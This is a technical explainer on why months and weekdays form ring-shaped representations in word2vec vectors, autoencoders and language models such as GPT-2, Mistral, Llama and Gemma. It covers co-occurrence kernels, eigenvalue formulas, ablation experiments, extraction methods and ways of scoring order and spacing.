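For the periodised exponential that fits the month counts in Wikipedia, the sum of cosines becomes a geometric series, and the eigenvalues for n words have a closed form:

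λ(k) = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q · cos(2πk/n) + q²), with q = e^(−2/(nσ))

Here q is the factor by which the association shrinks with each step along the calendar, before the contributions from earlier and later years are added. As k grows, the cosine falls and the denominator rises, so the eigenvalues decrease from k = 1 upwards for every value of σ, which guarantees the calendar order. Karkada and colleagues print the formula with an extra factor of 2/n, which a direct sum over the words does not produce. This factor scales all the eigenvalues equally, so it changes only their absolute size.

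The arbitrary σ of 0.5 used earlier to illustrate the month curve gives q = 0.717. The eigenvalues for k = 1 to 6 are 1.79, 0.61, 0.32, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.17, and the first two rings have radii of 0.55 and 0.32.

The formula also limits how much larger the first ring can be than the second. The ratio of λ(1) to λ(2) grows as the association fades more slowly, but for twelve months it never exceeds 3.73. The first ring is therefore at most 1.93 times as wide as the second, or 1.80 times for weekdays. A purely exponential kernel can't produce a flat month ring with nothing in the higher frequencies, so finding one in a language model would contradict this version of the theory. These limits assume that the diagonal also follows the exponential curve, which it doesn't in real counts.

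As the number of words grows, the squared radius at frequency k approaches a value proportional to 1/(1 + π²σ²k²). For σ = 0.5, this makes λ(1) 3.13 times λ(2), compared with 2.93 times for twelve months, so twelve points approximate a continuous year fairly well. Karkada and colleagues also treated date phrases such as "January 1" as single words, which gave them 365 points instead of twelve. Plotted on pairs of principal components, the dates traced the looping curves that the formula predicts for waves of different whole-number frequencies.

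### Averaged and direct predictions

Real tables are only roughly symmetric. For the averaged prediction, the mean entry at each interval goes into the formula for λ(k). For the direct prediction, a program computes the eigenvectors of the measured table:

1. Centre the table by subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean from its entries and adding back the overall mean.
2. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and sort them from the largest eigenvalue down.
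3. Multiply each eigenvector that has a positive eigenvalue by the square root of that eigenvalue.
4. Read each word's coordinates across the resulting columns. The first two columns normally hold the main ring.

An invented weekend effect shows how the two predictions differ. Take the original kernel and raise one pair, Saturday and Sunday, from 0.6 to 0.9. The averaged prediction spreads the increase over all seven neighbouring pairs, so C(1) becomes 0.643. The ring grows slightly and every gap remains 51.4 degrees. In the direct prediction the leading eigenvalues separate into 1.40 and 1.23, and the gaps become uneven:

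| Neighbouring days | Averaged prediction | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday and Sunday | 51.4° | 36° |
| Friday and Saturday; Sunday and Monday | 51.4° | 66° |
| Monday and Tuesday; Thursday and Friday | 51.4° | 46° |
| Tuesday and Wednesday; Wednesday and Thursday | 51.4° | 51° |

The gaps on either side of the weekend widen by 14 degrees, although the entries for those pairs have not changed. This happens because all seven gaps must add up to 360 degrees and each day's position depends on its whole row of the table. So a wide gap between Sunday and Monday in a language model does not necessarily mean that those days rarely co-occur.

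Real month counts from text8 show the same kind of splitting. Storan and colleagues filtered out the verb "may" and computed the eigenvectors of the measured month table. The first two belong to k = 1 and have eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59. The next two belong to k = 2 and have eigenvalues of 0.88 and 0.76. Perfect symmetry would make the two eigenvalues in each pair equal. The average of the first pair is 2.3 times that of the second, which is within the limit for exponential decay.

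Unequal eigenvalues stretch a circle into an ellipse. The main month ring is about 17% longer along one axis than the other, since √(2.17/1.59) is 1.17. This stretch alone would make the steps between months vary from about 26 to 35 degrees. The median step on this ring is 31 degrees, but the individual steps could still be quite uneven. On the second ring, Storan and colleagues measured a median step of 66 degrees, compared with an ideal 60.

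They assigned each eigenvector to a frequency by calculating how much of its squared length lies in the plane of the sine and cosine at each frequency. The largest share, which they call purity, is 0.99 and 0.86 for the first two eigenvectors and 0.92 and 0.88 for the next two. They estimate that a random direction would have a share of about 0.17 in any one plane. The check is much weaker for weekdays because only six dimensions remain after centring and each plane takes up two of them. A random direction therefore has a third of its squared length in each plane on average.

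Karkada and colleagues plot the word vectors from the direct prediction and overlay the theoretical ring from the averaged one. For their theoretical month ring, they smooth the counts further by fitting the exponential curve to the measured table, then calculate the ring from the fitted σ. The resulting ring is therefore also perfectly even and does not reflect anything peculiar to a single month.

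## Counting with the rest of the vocabulary

The month ring has so far come from the 144 co-occurrence counts of the months with one another. But word2vec learns from every pair of words in its vocabulary, and months also co-occur with words like "snow" and "harvest". Karkada and colleagues found that the counts with these other words are enough to produce the ring, even without the 144 counts between months.

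### The small table and the large one

For the small calculation, a program factorises the 12 × 12 month table and ignores all other words, as Storan and colleagues did.

For the large calculation, the program factorises the whole vocabulary's table, which is 25,000 × 25,000 for the 2023 Wikipedia corpus. It keeps the strongest eigenvectors, takes the twelve rows for the months, and runs principal component analysis on them.

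The small table takes little computation and leads directly to the formulas for angle and radius. It can't be used to predict where "Christmas" lies relative to the months, or what happens when the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce every count. It also gives the wrong absolute size for the ring, because the derivation from the kernel assumed that M* has no negative eigenvalues. In Wikipedia, about half of them are negative. A single set of vectors can't reproduce a negative eigenvalue, but word2vec can because it has two vectors per word, and a coordinate can have opposite signs in the two. The inner products among the word vectors alone then reproduce |M*|, which has the same eigenvectors as M* but with every eigenvalue made positive.

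Computing the month block of |M*| requires the whole vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues instead fitted their theoretical ring to the month block of M*, which they say is why their predictions usually get the ring's absolute size wrong. Their predictions of its shape are more accurate because the month block of |M*|, like that of M*, depends mostly on the interval between months and follows the same exponential curve except on the diagonal.

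### Deleting the months' counts with one another

To test how much the ring depends on the 144 entries, Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every month with every month, itself included, to the value expected by chance, which makes all 144 entries of M* zero. They kept the months' counts with the other 24,988 words and computed vectors of 1,000 dimensions from the altered table. The months still formed a ring in calendar order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the deleted co-occurrences. As in their other plots, they left "May" out when computing the axes.

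The small calculation fails completely here, since a table of zeros has no pattern to find.

The published result for the month ring comes from editing the co-occurrence table, although the paper's abstract describes the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. Deleting sentences would be a different test, because it would also remove the months' counts with every other word in those sentences, and it would leave pairs of months that fall within 16 words of each other but in neighbouring sentences. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos in which word analogies, such as those involving king and queen, survived the deletion of sentences.

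In a second experiment, Karkada and colleagues used a much smaller table of 22 words, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with zeros between the months. The months came out in the right order, this time with "May" included. With a hundred seasonal words, the result matched the original table very well. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore the order, although they outnumbered the ten seasonal words.

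The researchers measured the error after Procrustes alignment, which rotates or reflects one set of points to match another as closely as possible. With seasonal helper words, the error fell as 1/√H, where H is the number of helpers, so quadrupling the number of helpers halves the error. Averaging independent noisy measurements reduces error at the same rate, which suggests that each helper provides a separate noisy measurement of the calendar.

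The choice of helpers makes these results look somewhat better than they are. To score a word, the researchers in effect drew an arrow for each month towards its place on a twelve-hour clock face. They scaled each arrow by the word's affinity with that month, computed from the vectors, and added the arrows up. The length of the sum measures how seasonal the word is, and its direction gives the time of year. Words score highest when their affinities rise and fall once a year in calendar order. Even in a table of pure noise, the ten highest-scoring words out of 25,000 would tend to show this pattern.

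The whole-vocabulary ablation involves no such selection, so it is the stronger evidence. Adding more helpers drawn at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, but more slowly than adding the seasonal words.

### Why other words can carry the ring

In the 22-word table, let B be the 12 × 10 block of month-by-helper entries. If we ignore the helpers' counts with one another, the month parts of the table's eigenvectors are the eigenvectors of BBᵀ, a 12 × 12 table whose entry for two months is the inner product of their rows in B. Two months therefore get similar vectors if they co-occur with the same helpers, even if they never co-occur with each other. For example, January and February have similar rows because both co-occur with "ski" more than with "beach". If the helpers peak at times spread evenly over the year, BBᵀ is close to translation symmetric and the ring follows as before.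 Number words have much the same entries in every month's row, so they add nothing to BBᵀ that would order the months.

Karkada and colleagues trace the helpers' pattern to a hidden variable, the time of year t, which shifts the frequency of many words together. In their model, word i has an average frequency P(i) and a peak season tᵢ. Its frequency at season t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

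The curve g is the same for all words. It is symmetric, highest at zero and lowest half a year away, and it averages zero over the year.

Now suppose that all seasons are equally common in the text and that, within a season, words occur independently of one another. The probability of finding i and j together is the average of P(i | t) · P(j | t) over the year. Multiplying out the brackets gives 1, two terms with a single g, and one term with a product of two. The single terms average zero, which leaves

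P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) · g(u + Δ) over all times u in the year. The ratio R of actual to expected co-occurrence is therefore 1 + K. This makes PMI equal to log(1 + K) and M* equal to 2K/(2 + K). Both depend only on the interval between the two peaks, so the model derives translation symmetry from the hidden season instead of assuming it.

Suppose every word is 1.5 times as frequent as its average during the six months around its peak, and half as frequent as average during the other six. Two words with the same peak have R = (1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.25. R is 1.17 for peaks one month apart, 1.00 for three months, and 0.75 for six months. If the curve g falls away from its peak, the kernel always falls as the interval grows, which puts the months in calendar order.

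The exponential curve that fits the months is positive even at six months, which means that months half a year apart co-occur more than chance predicts. The model can't reproduce this, because its K averages zero over all intervals, so words with opposite peaks have to co-occur less than chance predicts. Months must share something besides the season, and their use in dates is an obvious candidate. If that use adds about the same amount to every pair of months, centring removes it and the ring doesn't change.

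The hidden season also explains why the ablation does so little damage. The eigenvalue of the yearly pattern adds up contributions from all N seasonal words, so it grows in proportion to N. In the invented example it is about 0.1 · N, or 100 for a thousand seasonal words. Zeroing 144 entries, none larger than 2, can shift an eigenvalue by at most 24, however large N is. Karkada and colleagues use standard theorems to show that the ablation also barely changes the leading eigenvectors, and therefore the word vectors, when N is large.

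This argument requires many seasonal words, so it doesn't cover the 22-word table, where the zeros fill 144 of the 484 entries (about 30%). In that table, the ring depends on the similarity between the rows of B.

Real words also differ in ways unrelated to the season, such as gender or whether they are singular or plural. Karkada and colleagues add these differences to the model as yes-or-no attributes, which multiply the co-occurrence of two words by a factor independent of the season. Since PMI is a logarithm, the factors become separate terms in a sum, and the seasonal patterns keep their own eigenvectors. The separation is exact because the model has a word for every combination of season and attributes. No real vocabulary does, so the separation is at best approximate in real text.

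### Month rings in autoencoders

A month ring also appears in networks that learn from text without any co-occurrence table. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders, which compress an input into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. Each input was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They left out words like "the" and "of", and trained on 1.6 million such lists. The network compressed each list x to 1,000 numbers, Wx, and rebuilt it as

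ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and b is a list of learned offsets. Each word has one column of W, which serves as its vector.

In these lists, January occurs with February and December more often than with August. Principal component analysis gives a ring for both the months' zeros and ones and the twelve learned columns. Prieto and colleagues measured ordinary correlation over whole paragraphs, whereas the month tables use M* over 16 words, so the ring seems to depend little on the counting method.

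Placing related words close together helps the autoencoder reconstruct its input. The vectors for "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months with which these words co-occur, so "December" in the input helps to rebuild "Christmas". When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network gives it a value of about 0.2 instead of the correct value of 1. In 81% of the test samples containing "Christmas", the other words brought the value closer to 1. If all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel.

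An autoencoder arranges the months in a ring only when its compressed layer is small. Prieto and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on twelve artificial months. It arranged them in a ring when the compressed layer had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and at right angles to one another when it had twelve. On Wikipedia text, the month ring also disappeared as the compressed layer grew, and it disappeared at a smaller size than the ordering of the Roman numerals did. Word2vec-like vectors behave differently because they are fitted to the co-occurrence table, so extra dimensions only reproduce the table better. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the text, and with enough dimensions it can store every word separately.

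Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer on WikiText-103 to list the words that had occurred so far in the text, and it also arranged the months in a ring. The model still learned from which words occur together, so the result doesn't show that predicting the next word would produce the same ring.

Rings can come from the task a network learns, not only from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers from 0 to 112, with sums starting again from 0 after 112. Every pair of numbers occurred only once, so no two numbers were correlated, but the network still arranged them in circles. Accuracy was 94% with only the circular directions kept and 3% with them removed.

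### Helper words for weekdays

Prieto and colleagues also plot weekday vectors from WikiText and describe them as having structure beyond a flat circle, but they give no measurements. They repeated the main experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and report a ring of weekdays in the figure caption and a ring of months in the accompanying text. The published ablation and helper-word experiments cover only months.

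Fewer other words probably help predict the weekday ring than the month ring, because seasons affect weather, farming, sport and holidays, which all have their own vocabularies. Some words do vary with the day of the week. *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (2011) compared tweets from Saturdays and Tuesdays between May 2009 and December 2010, and found that "hangover", "drunk" and "bored" were more frequent on Saturdays and "lunch" was less frequent. *Macroscopic and microscopic statistical properties observed in blog entries* (2009) reports that "hospital", "office" and "school" appear more often on working days in Japanese blogs, but that most words need no correction for the day of the week.

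Both studies sorted text by the day on which people wrote it. The theory depends on how often "hangover" occurs near "Saturday" compared with "Tuesday", and people writing on a Saturday may have no reason to name the day. People's associations with the day names are closer to this. Ellis, Wiseman and Jenkins (2015), in *Mental Representations of Weekdays*, found that people gave fewer associations for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday than for the other days. Counts from a corpus could show a different pattern.

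The number of helpers matters less than where in the week they peak. If all of them only separated Saturday and Sunday from the working days, B would have just two kinds of row, and after centring BBᵀ would have a single pattern, which puts the seven days at two points on a line. Turning the line into a ring requires other helpers, such as words that favour Monday over Friday. If these are scarce, the day-of-week ring must depend more than the month ring does on the direct counts between names, and the middle of the week should be its least certain part.

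Nobody appears to have tested this, but the month experiment could easily be adapted to weekdays. One would set the 49 weekday entries in the Wikipedia table to zero, recompute the 1,000-dimensional vectors and check whether the ring remains. Scoring the vocabulary with seven arrows instead of twelve would show how many helper words the weekdays have and on which days they peak.

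## Extracting the rings from GPT-2, Mistral and Llama

A language model's vector for "Monday" changes with the context and from layer to layer, whereas word2vec has one fixed vector for each word. To get seven weekday vectors from GPT-2, Mistral or Llama, a researcher has to choose a text, a layer and a token, then reduce many activations to one vector per day. These choices affect the shape of the ring and sometimes whether a ring is visible.

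### Clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues found the rings with a search that did not start from calendar words. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activation vector x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ D · ReLU(E · x)

The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, usually called features, and E · x gives each feature's weight before ReLU sets negative weights to zero. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises non-zero weights, so few features are active on any one token. A sparse autoencoder expands its input, unlike the autoencoders that produced month rings from Wikipedia, which compressed theirs. Engels and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 features for Mistral 7B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers.

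Two features can span the plane of a ring, but both would be active for almost every weekday, which increases the penalty. The penalty is lower when many features are spread around the circle and only the nearest few are active for each day. In a test on artificial data, ten features trained on a single circle spread out around it. Neighbouring features point in similar directions, so grouping features by direction should put all of a ring's features in one cluster.

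For GPT-2 small, the researchers took about 25,000 ready-made features from layer 7, sorted them into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters by eye. For Mistral, they linked each layer 8 feature to its two nearest neighbours and cut every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This left about 2,700 connected groups, of which they inspected about 2,000. If the cut-off is too low, all the features merge into one group, and if it is too high, the ring breaks into single features.

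To see what a cluster encodes, they ran text through the autoencoder and kept only that cluster's terms in the sum, skipping tokens on which none of the cluster's features was active. The principal components of these partial sums show the ring without most of the other information in the activation.

They also scored the GPT-2 clusters automatically, using two measures averaged over several planes. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow straight band, and a high value suggests that the plane combines features that are never active together. The separability index measures how much a point's position on one axis reveals about its position on the other, at the rotation where it reveals least. It is zero if the plane combines two unrelated quantities. A ring should have a low mixture index and a high separability index. Ranked by (1 − mixture index) × separability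 index, the weekday cluster came 9th of 1,000 and the month cluster 28th. Another way of combining the scores put them 8th and 105th. The scores can shorten a search, but neither measures calendar order, so a person still has to recognise the ring.

A ring from a sparse autoencoder needs some cleaning before it can be compared with word counts. The Mistral weekday cluster also responds to "weekend", with points between those for Saturday and Sunday, and the month cluster responds to the seasons, with "winter" between December and January, so the comparison should include only the points for the day and month names. The radius is also hard to interpret because the points form a cone that widens with the strength of the signal, and the researchers rescaled every Mistral activation to the same length before training.

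Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, re-examined the Mistral clusters. They scaled each reconstructed vector to length 1, which removes the differences in strength, and plotted three components instead of two. Both rings bend through the third component, which the flat plots had hidden. They checked this visually, while their numerical tests cover colours, years and dates. For dates, they report a correlation of 0.97 between the distance along the loop and the number of days between two dates. However, the date vectors come from an OpenAI text-embedding model, which gives one vector for a whole phrase such as "1st January", so the result does not measure a ring in Mistral or GPT-2.

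### Reading the ring from prompts

Prompts are simpler to use than sparse autoencoders and let researchers control which words surround the weekday. Engels and colleagues wrote a short introductory sentence followed by an arithmetic prompt such as "Two days from Monday is", and read the activation at "Monday". Seven starting days and seven durations gave 49 weekday prompts, and the twelve months gave 144. Their clearest examples came from layer 30 of Mistral for weekdays and layer 5 of Llama 3 8B for months.

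The duration comes before the weekday in these prompts, so the activation at "Monday" also contains information about the number. Engels and colleagues attribute much of the straight-line structure in their plots to this information. Averaging the activations for each starting day helps, because every starting day occurs with the same seven numbers.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used similar questions but extracted a different ring. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the layer 28 activations at the last token before the answer. They then averaged the activations by correct answer, so the average for Wednesday includes both "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday". After reducing the activations to 64 principal components,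 they fitted a smooth closed curve through the averages.

This ring represents the day the model is about to name, rather than a day in the text. Gupta and colleagues found that on prompts of this kind, the seven weekday names received 74% of the next-token probability at the answer position, compared with 2% at the end of their own test sentences. The model also puts most of its remaining probability on the neighbouring days, and Wurgaft and colleagues showed that the output probabilities alone form a circle. A ring measured just before the answer could therefore partly reflect which days the model confuses. Word counts are based on words in the text, so the weekday token is the better place to look for their effect.

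Gupta and colleagues read the activation at that token in their twenty sentence templates. But averaging over templates helps only if the words before the weekday vary, because these transformers compute each token's vector from that token and the ones before it. In "On Monday, she missed her train", only "On" comes before the weekday, so every template with this opening produces the same activation at "Monday".

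The words before the weekday can also move it around the ring. In the prompt "It was {time} on {day}", clock times shifted the weekdays by up to 6.3 degrees on average, and phrases about the weather shifted them by similar amounts. An equal shift in all seven days rotates the ring without changing the gaps between them. But if some days appear in different contexts from others, a shift of this size could create or hide much of the roughly eight-degree unevenness in Llama's ring. Every weekday therefore needs the same set of contexts.

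### The extraction designed for comparison with counts

Karkada and colleagues used a single prompt for each month, "The month of the year is x", and recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations at the final token after each of its 26 layers. For both the activations and the word counts, they computed a centred Gram matrix and plotted the leading principal components. The other extractions described here were not designed to test a prediction from counts, so their results can differ from a count-based ring for reasons unrelated to the theory, such as centring or rescaling.

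A single prompt gives no estimate of how much the ring depends on the wording. It also makes a month more likely, which helps distinguish the month "May" from the verb but makes the context very different from ordinary text. The method is easy to transfer to GPT-2, Mistral and Llama, but it would be better with many contexts instead of one.

### Natural text with the weekday swapped

Gupta and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on excerpts of ordinary text from FineWeb, each ending in a weekday, and recorded the layer 28 activations at that final token. They used 16,879 excerpts to find the plane of the ring and measured the other 32,799 in that plane, with no document contributing to both groups. This split guards against choosing a plane that happens to suit only one sample.

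The weekdays overlapped in the raw activations. Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, while the averages for neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. Gupta and colleagues then made seven versions of every excerpt, one for each day, by changing only the final weekday. When they subtracted the mean activation of the seven versions from each version's activation, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the days formed seven distinct clusters. Most of the original scatter came from the preceding text, which moved the activations for all seven days in the same direction.

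For a comparison with word counts, swapping the days matters more than subtracting the mean. When every day appears in the same contexts, subtracting each context's mean shifts all seven averages equally, so the shape they form doesn't change. Without swapping, each day's average also reflects the kind of text where that day is common. If Thursday appears more often in news reports and Saturday in event listings, part of the distance between their averages will come from the difference between news and listings.

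Swapping can turn "Good Friday" into "Good Tuesday", a phrase that appears rarely or never in the model's training data. Leaving out fixed names such as "Good Friday" avoids the worst cases. Gupta and colleagues applied the method only to weekdays, but it would also work for months if the text before the name makes clear that "May" is a month.

### Layer and token position

| Source | Model and layer | Text | Token |
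|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues, clusters | GPT-2 small, layer 7; Mistral 7B, layer 8 | running text | any token that activates the cluster |
| Engels and colleagues, sums | Mistral 7B, layer 30 (weekdays); Llama 3 8B, layer 5 (months) | 49 or 144 sums | starting day or month |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 28 | calendar questions | last token before the answer |
| Gupta and colleagues, templates | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-2 XL, layer 2 | 20 sentences per day | weekday |
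| Gupta and colleagues, web text | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 | 49,678 excerpts | weekday |
| Karkada and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, all 26 layers | one sentence per month | month |

Differences between these rings could come from the model, the layer, the token or the text. For example, the GPT-2 used for the clusters is much smaller than GPT-2 XL.

A ring appears at the weekday token from the early layers onward. Gupta and colleagues could identify the weekday from Llama's activations at that token with near-perfect accuracy from the earliest layers, and the seven weekday averages from neutral sentences stayed in calendar order at every layer from 2 to 28. Engels and colleagues looked only at the top two components of their sums and saw a ring at many layers but not all. The two findings are compatible because the full activation space can contain a ring even when the duration fills the top components.

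The model has to move information about the day from earlier tokens to the answer position. In Gupta and colleagues' test on calendar questions, accuracy in identifying the correct answer at that position was at chance at layer 2 and did not pass 80% until layer 18. Looking for a ring there in an early layer will therefore fail, whatever the word counts predict.

The activation at the weekday token is closest to a fixed word vector in an early layer, because the model has added little information from the context by then. Early layers are therefore a natural place to test a theory about word vectors, although for months, "May" is still off the circle in Gemma's early layers. Picking the layer with the roundest ring would bias the comparison in favour of the theory, so it is better to show the result for every layer.

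### Finding the calendar among the components

The ring may not lie in the leading components, so researchers have to identify which ones contain it. For the clock-time prompts, where the ring lies in components two and three, Gupta and colleagues measured how much of each component's variance came from differences between the averages for each hour or each weekday. Differences between hours made up 99% of the variance in the first component, while differences between weekdays made up 91% in the second and 97% in the third. This is the same calculation as for translation symmetry, but with weekdays as the groups instead of intervals.

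If every day of the week appears with the same hours, averaging over the hours before computing the components removes clock time. The seven averages have at most six components, all of which describe differences between days of the week. The leading component could still be something other than the ring, such as a contrast between the weekend and the working days.

Engels and colleagues found the circle harder to extract at the final token of their sums, where Mistral produces its answer. The top components there showed no circle, because information about the starting day and the duration interfered. They fitted a regression that predicts each activation from these two variables and subtracted the prediction. What remained at layer 25 formed a clear circle, in the order of the answers. Averaging by answer should remove the same interference if the prompts cover every combination, because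 each answer then occurs exactly once with each starting day and each duration.

A search through many planes can find a ring by chance. Six components give 15 planes, one for each pair, and seven random points fall in calendar order around a given centre with a probability of 1 in 360. The chance that at least one plane shows the right order is therefore at most about 4%. This is low enough for a single test, but not for a search through 32 layers. For the twelve months, the risk is negligible.

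Fitting a plane with calendar labels is much riskier. For their experiments on calendar sums, Engels and colleagues trained a circular probe, a linear map from the top five components to evenly spaced points on a circle. This suited their purpose, which was to change the day inside the model. Using the probe to measure shape would come close to assuming the answer, because a linear map can send seven averages that span six dimensions to a perfect heptagon in any order, even a shuffled one, and five dimensions are nearly enough. A ring from such a probe is therefore weak evidence of the spacing in the model.

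Engels and colleagues projected Mistral's activations from the weekday sums onto the plane from the sparse autoencoder. The days again formed a circle, even though the plane had been chosen using a different kind of text.

### Centring and split words

Angles around a ring depend on where its centre is. The safest choice is the mean of the seven or twelve averages, which gives each name equal weight. The mean of all activations would lie closer to the more frequent names, so in web text with many Saturdays and Sundays, the angle between those two days would look too wide. Without centring, the first component mostly points from the origin towards what all the names have in common.

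The table of counts needs to be centred in the same way as the models' representations. Real months are not perfectly symmetric, so centring one without the other could create a difference between the two.

Names that the tokenizer splits into several tokens cause trouble because the vector is read from only one of them, normally the last. If a tokenizer split "September", "November" and "December" so that all three ended in the token "ember", their vectors at that token would start out identical, and the three months could end up too close together. Karkada and colleagues had a related problem with the names of US states in Gemma. The first component separated two-token names such as "New York" and "West Virginia" from the rest, so they left that component out of their plots. Gemma also splits numbers into digits, which makes its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar.

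All seven weekdays are single tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-2 XL. Each weekday has one token with a leading space and another without, so mixing sentence openings with mid-sentence uses would combine two different tokens. The tokenization of month names also needs to be checked in each model.

### A protocol for comparison with counts

These steps combine the swapped contexts from Gupta et al. with the Gram matrices from Karkada et al. They are a suggestion, not an established procedure.

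1. Collect several hundred passages that end in a weekday or month, leave out fixed names such as "Good Friday", and make a version of each passage with every weekday or month in the final position.
2. Check that each name is a single token in every model, always with a space in front.
3. Record the residual stream at the name after every layer.
4. Average the activations for each name, subtract the mean of these averages, and compute the Gram matrix. Centre the table of counts in the same way, and if "May" is left out on one side, leave it out on the other.
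5. Test the order with the shortest closed tour through the averages in the full activation space.
6. Use half of the passages to choose a pair of principal components, and measure angles and distances on the other half. State which components they are and how many pairs you examined.
7. Resample the passages to get error bars, as for the counts, and report all layers.

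## Comparing order and spacing

The co-occurrence counts and the language model each give a set of seven points for the days or twelve for the months. Scoring their agreement involves reading off the order of the points in each set, laying one set over the other, and measuring the angle between each word's two positions. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels shows how much agreement to expect by chance.

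### Reading the order

In a plane, sorting the words by their angle around the centre gives their order. In more dimensions, the shortest closed tour through the points gives it. A ring of n words has (n − 1)!/2 possible orders if rotations and mirror images count as the same order. This gives 6!/2 = 360 orders for the weekdays and 11!/2 = 19,958,400 for the months, few enough for a program to measure every tour. If the positions were random, the chance of getting the calendar order would be 1 in 360 for the weekdays and 1 in 19,958,400 for the months.

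An almost correct order is much more likely to arise by chance for weekdays than for months. If two neighbouring days swap places, five of the seven pairs of calendar neighbours are still side by side. Of the 360 possible orders, 15 (about 4%) keep at least five pairs together. Swapping two neighbouring months leaves ten of the twelve pairs together, and only 55 of the almost 20 million possible orders keep at least that many.

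Gupta and colleagues found the calendar order in Llama at every layer from 2 to 28. These 27 results are far from independent, because each layer only adds an update to the vector it receives, so finding the right order in many layers adds little evidence beyond finding it in one.

### Aligning the rings and scoring each word

The theory leaves the rotation of a ring open, and also whether it runs clockwise or anticlockwise. Procrustes alignment settles both. In a plane, it needs only two sums. After centring both sets, let (p, q) be a word's predicted position and (x, y) its measured one, and add up over all the words:

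A = Σ (p·x + q·y) and B = Σ (p·y − q·x)

The best rotation of the predicted ring is the angle whose cosine is proportional to A and whose sine is proportional to B. The quality of the fit is √(A² + B²). Changing the sign of every q and repeating the calculation gives the fit for the mirror image. The comparison uses the better of the two fits.

Each word's score is the cosine of the angle between its two positions, measured from the centre. The score is 1 if the positions lie in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Within one plane, it does not depend on distance from the centre, so it needs no scale factor.

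The chance level is found by shuffling the labels on one side, aligning again and recomputing the mean cosine. It is well above zero because the alignment picks the rotation that best fits the shuffled ring. A rough calculation for evenly spaced points gives a mean of about 0.35 for twelve months and 0.47 for seven weekdays, since fewer points are easier to fit. A mean cosine of 0.5 would therefore be barely above chance for weekdays. If the ring was found by searching several planes, the chance level will be too low unless that search is repeated for every shuffle.

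### The text8 scores

Storan and colleagues scored the months in text8 this way, using the first two rings and aligning each one separately. The mean cosine between the averaged prediction and the vectors derived from the counts was 0.96, or an angle of 16 degrees. Without the filter that removes the verb "may", it was 0.90, or 26 degrees. In 500 shuffles of the month names, the mean was 0.35, and 95% of them scored below 0.53.

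The vectors and the prediction in this test both came from the measured month table, not from a language model, so the score of 0.96 measures how little difference the averaging makes. Both this score and the 87% of the variance that the interval averages explain are evidence of symmetry within the counts.

Within each plane, the averaged prediction is the same for every corpus. A high cosine between it and a language model's ring would therefore show only that the model's months are in order and roughly evenly spaced.

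The same method can test for symmetry inside a model. Storan and colleagues applied it to ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on sequences of musical chords. They averaged the entries of the model's own Gram matrix that should be equal under the symmetry, derived a prediction from the result, and compared it with the model's vectors, finding a mean cosine of 0.91. Again, the prediction and the vectors came from the same source, here the model, so the result shows that the model's chords are nearly symmetric but not that chord counts caused the symmetry.

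### Gemma's months

The published comparison between month counts and a language model is visual. Karkada and colleagues plotted the ring calculated from their fitted exponential kernel alongside Wikipedia word vectors and Gemma 2 2B activations, each with its Gram matrix. They call the agreement excellent but report no cosine or alignment error for Gemma.

The plots support the claims that Gemma's months form a closed loop in calendar order, without large gaps, and that two months are less similar the further apart they are in the year. The plots can't show whether any remaining unevenness in Gemma follows the counts, because the prediction has no unevenness. The counts also came only from Wikipedia, which can be only part of Gemma's training data.

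One easy way to quantify this comparison is to correlate the 66 entries above the diagonal of one centred Gram matrix with those of the other, using shuffled months as the baseline. This avoids choosing a plane, and it leaves out the diagonal, where the exponential curve fits badly.

Storan and colleagues compared text and a language model numerically, using the names of stars and constellations. In both, they measured how similarity falls as two objects lie further apart in the sky. The curve from four stargazing guides had a correlation of 0.95 with the curve from Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. But they had picked those guides from 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them followed distance in the sky. In addition, any two curves that fall steadily will correlate strongly. This second problem would also affect a correlation between the month kernels of Wikipedia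 and Gemma, which would compare only six intervals.

### Why order is a weak test

The calendar order of the ring rules out chance, but it hardly distinguishes between explanations. Any kernel that decreases as the interval between two days or months grows predicts this order, so counts from Wikipedia, news or novels could differ greatly and still produce it. We would also expect the same order if the ring exists because it helps the model with calendar arithmetic.

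Even spacing also fails to distinguish the two explanations. All symmetric tables predict it, and so does the arithmetic explanation, since adding one day should move the same distance around the ring from any starting day. Uneven spacing could distinguish them. If a model placed Saturday and Sunday close together, and the counts predicted this, the arithmetic explanation would not account for it.

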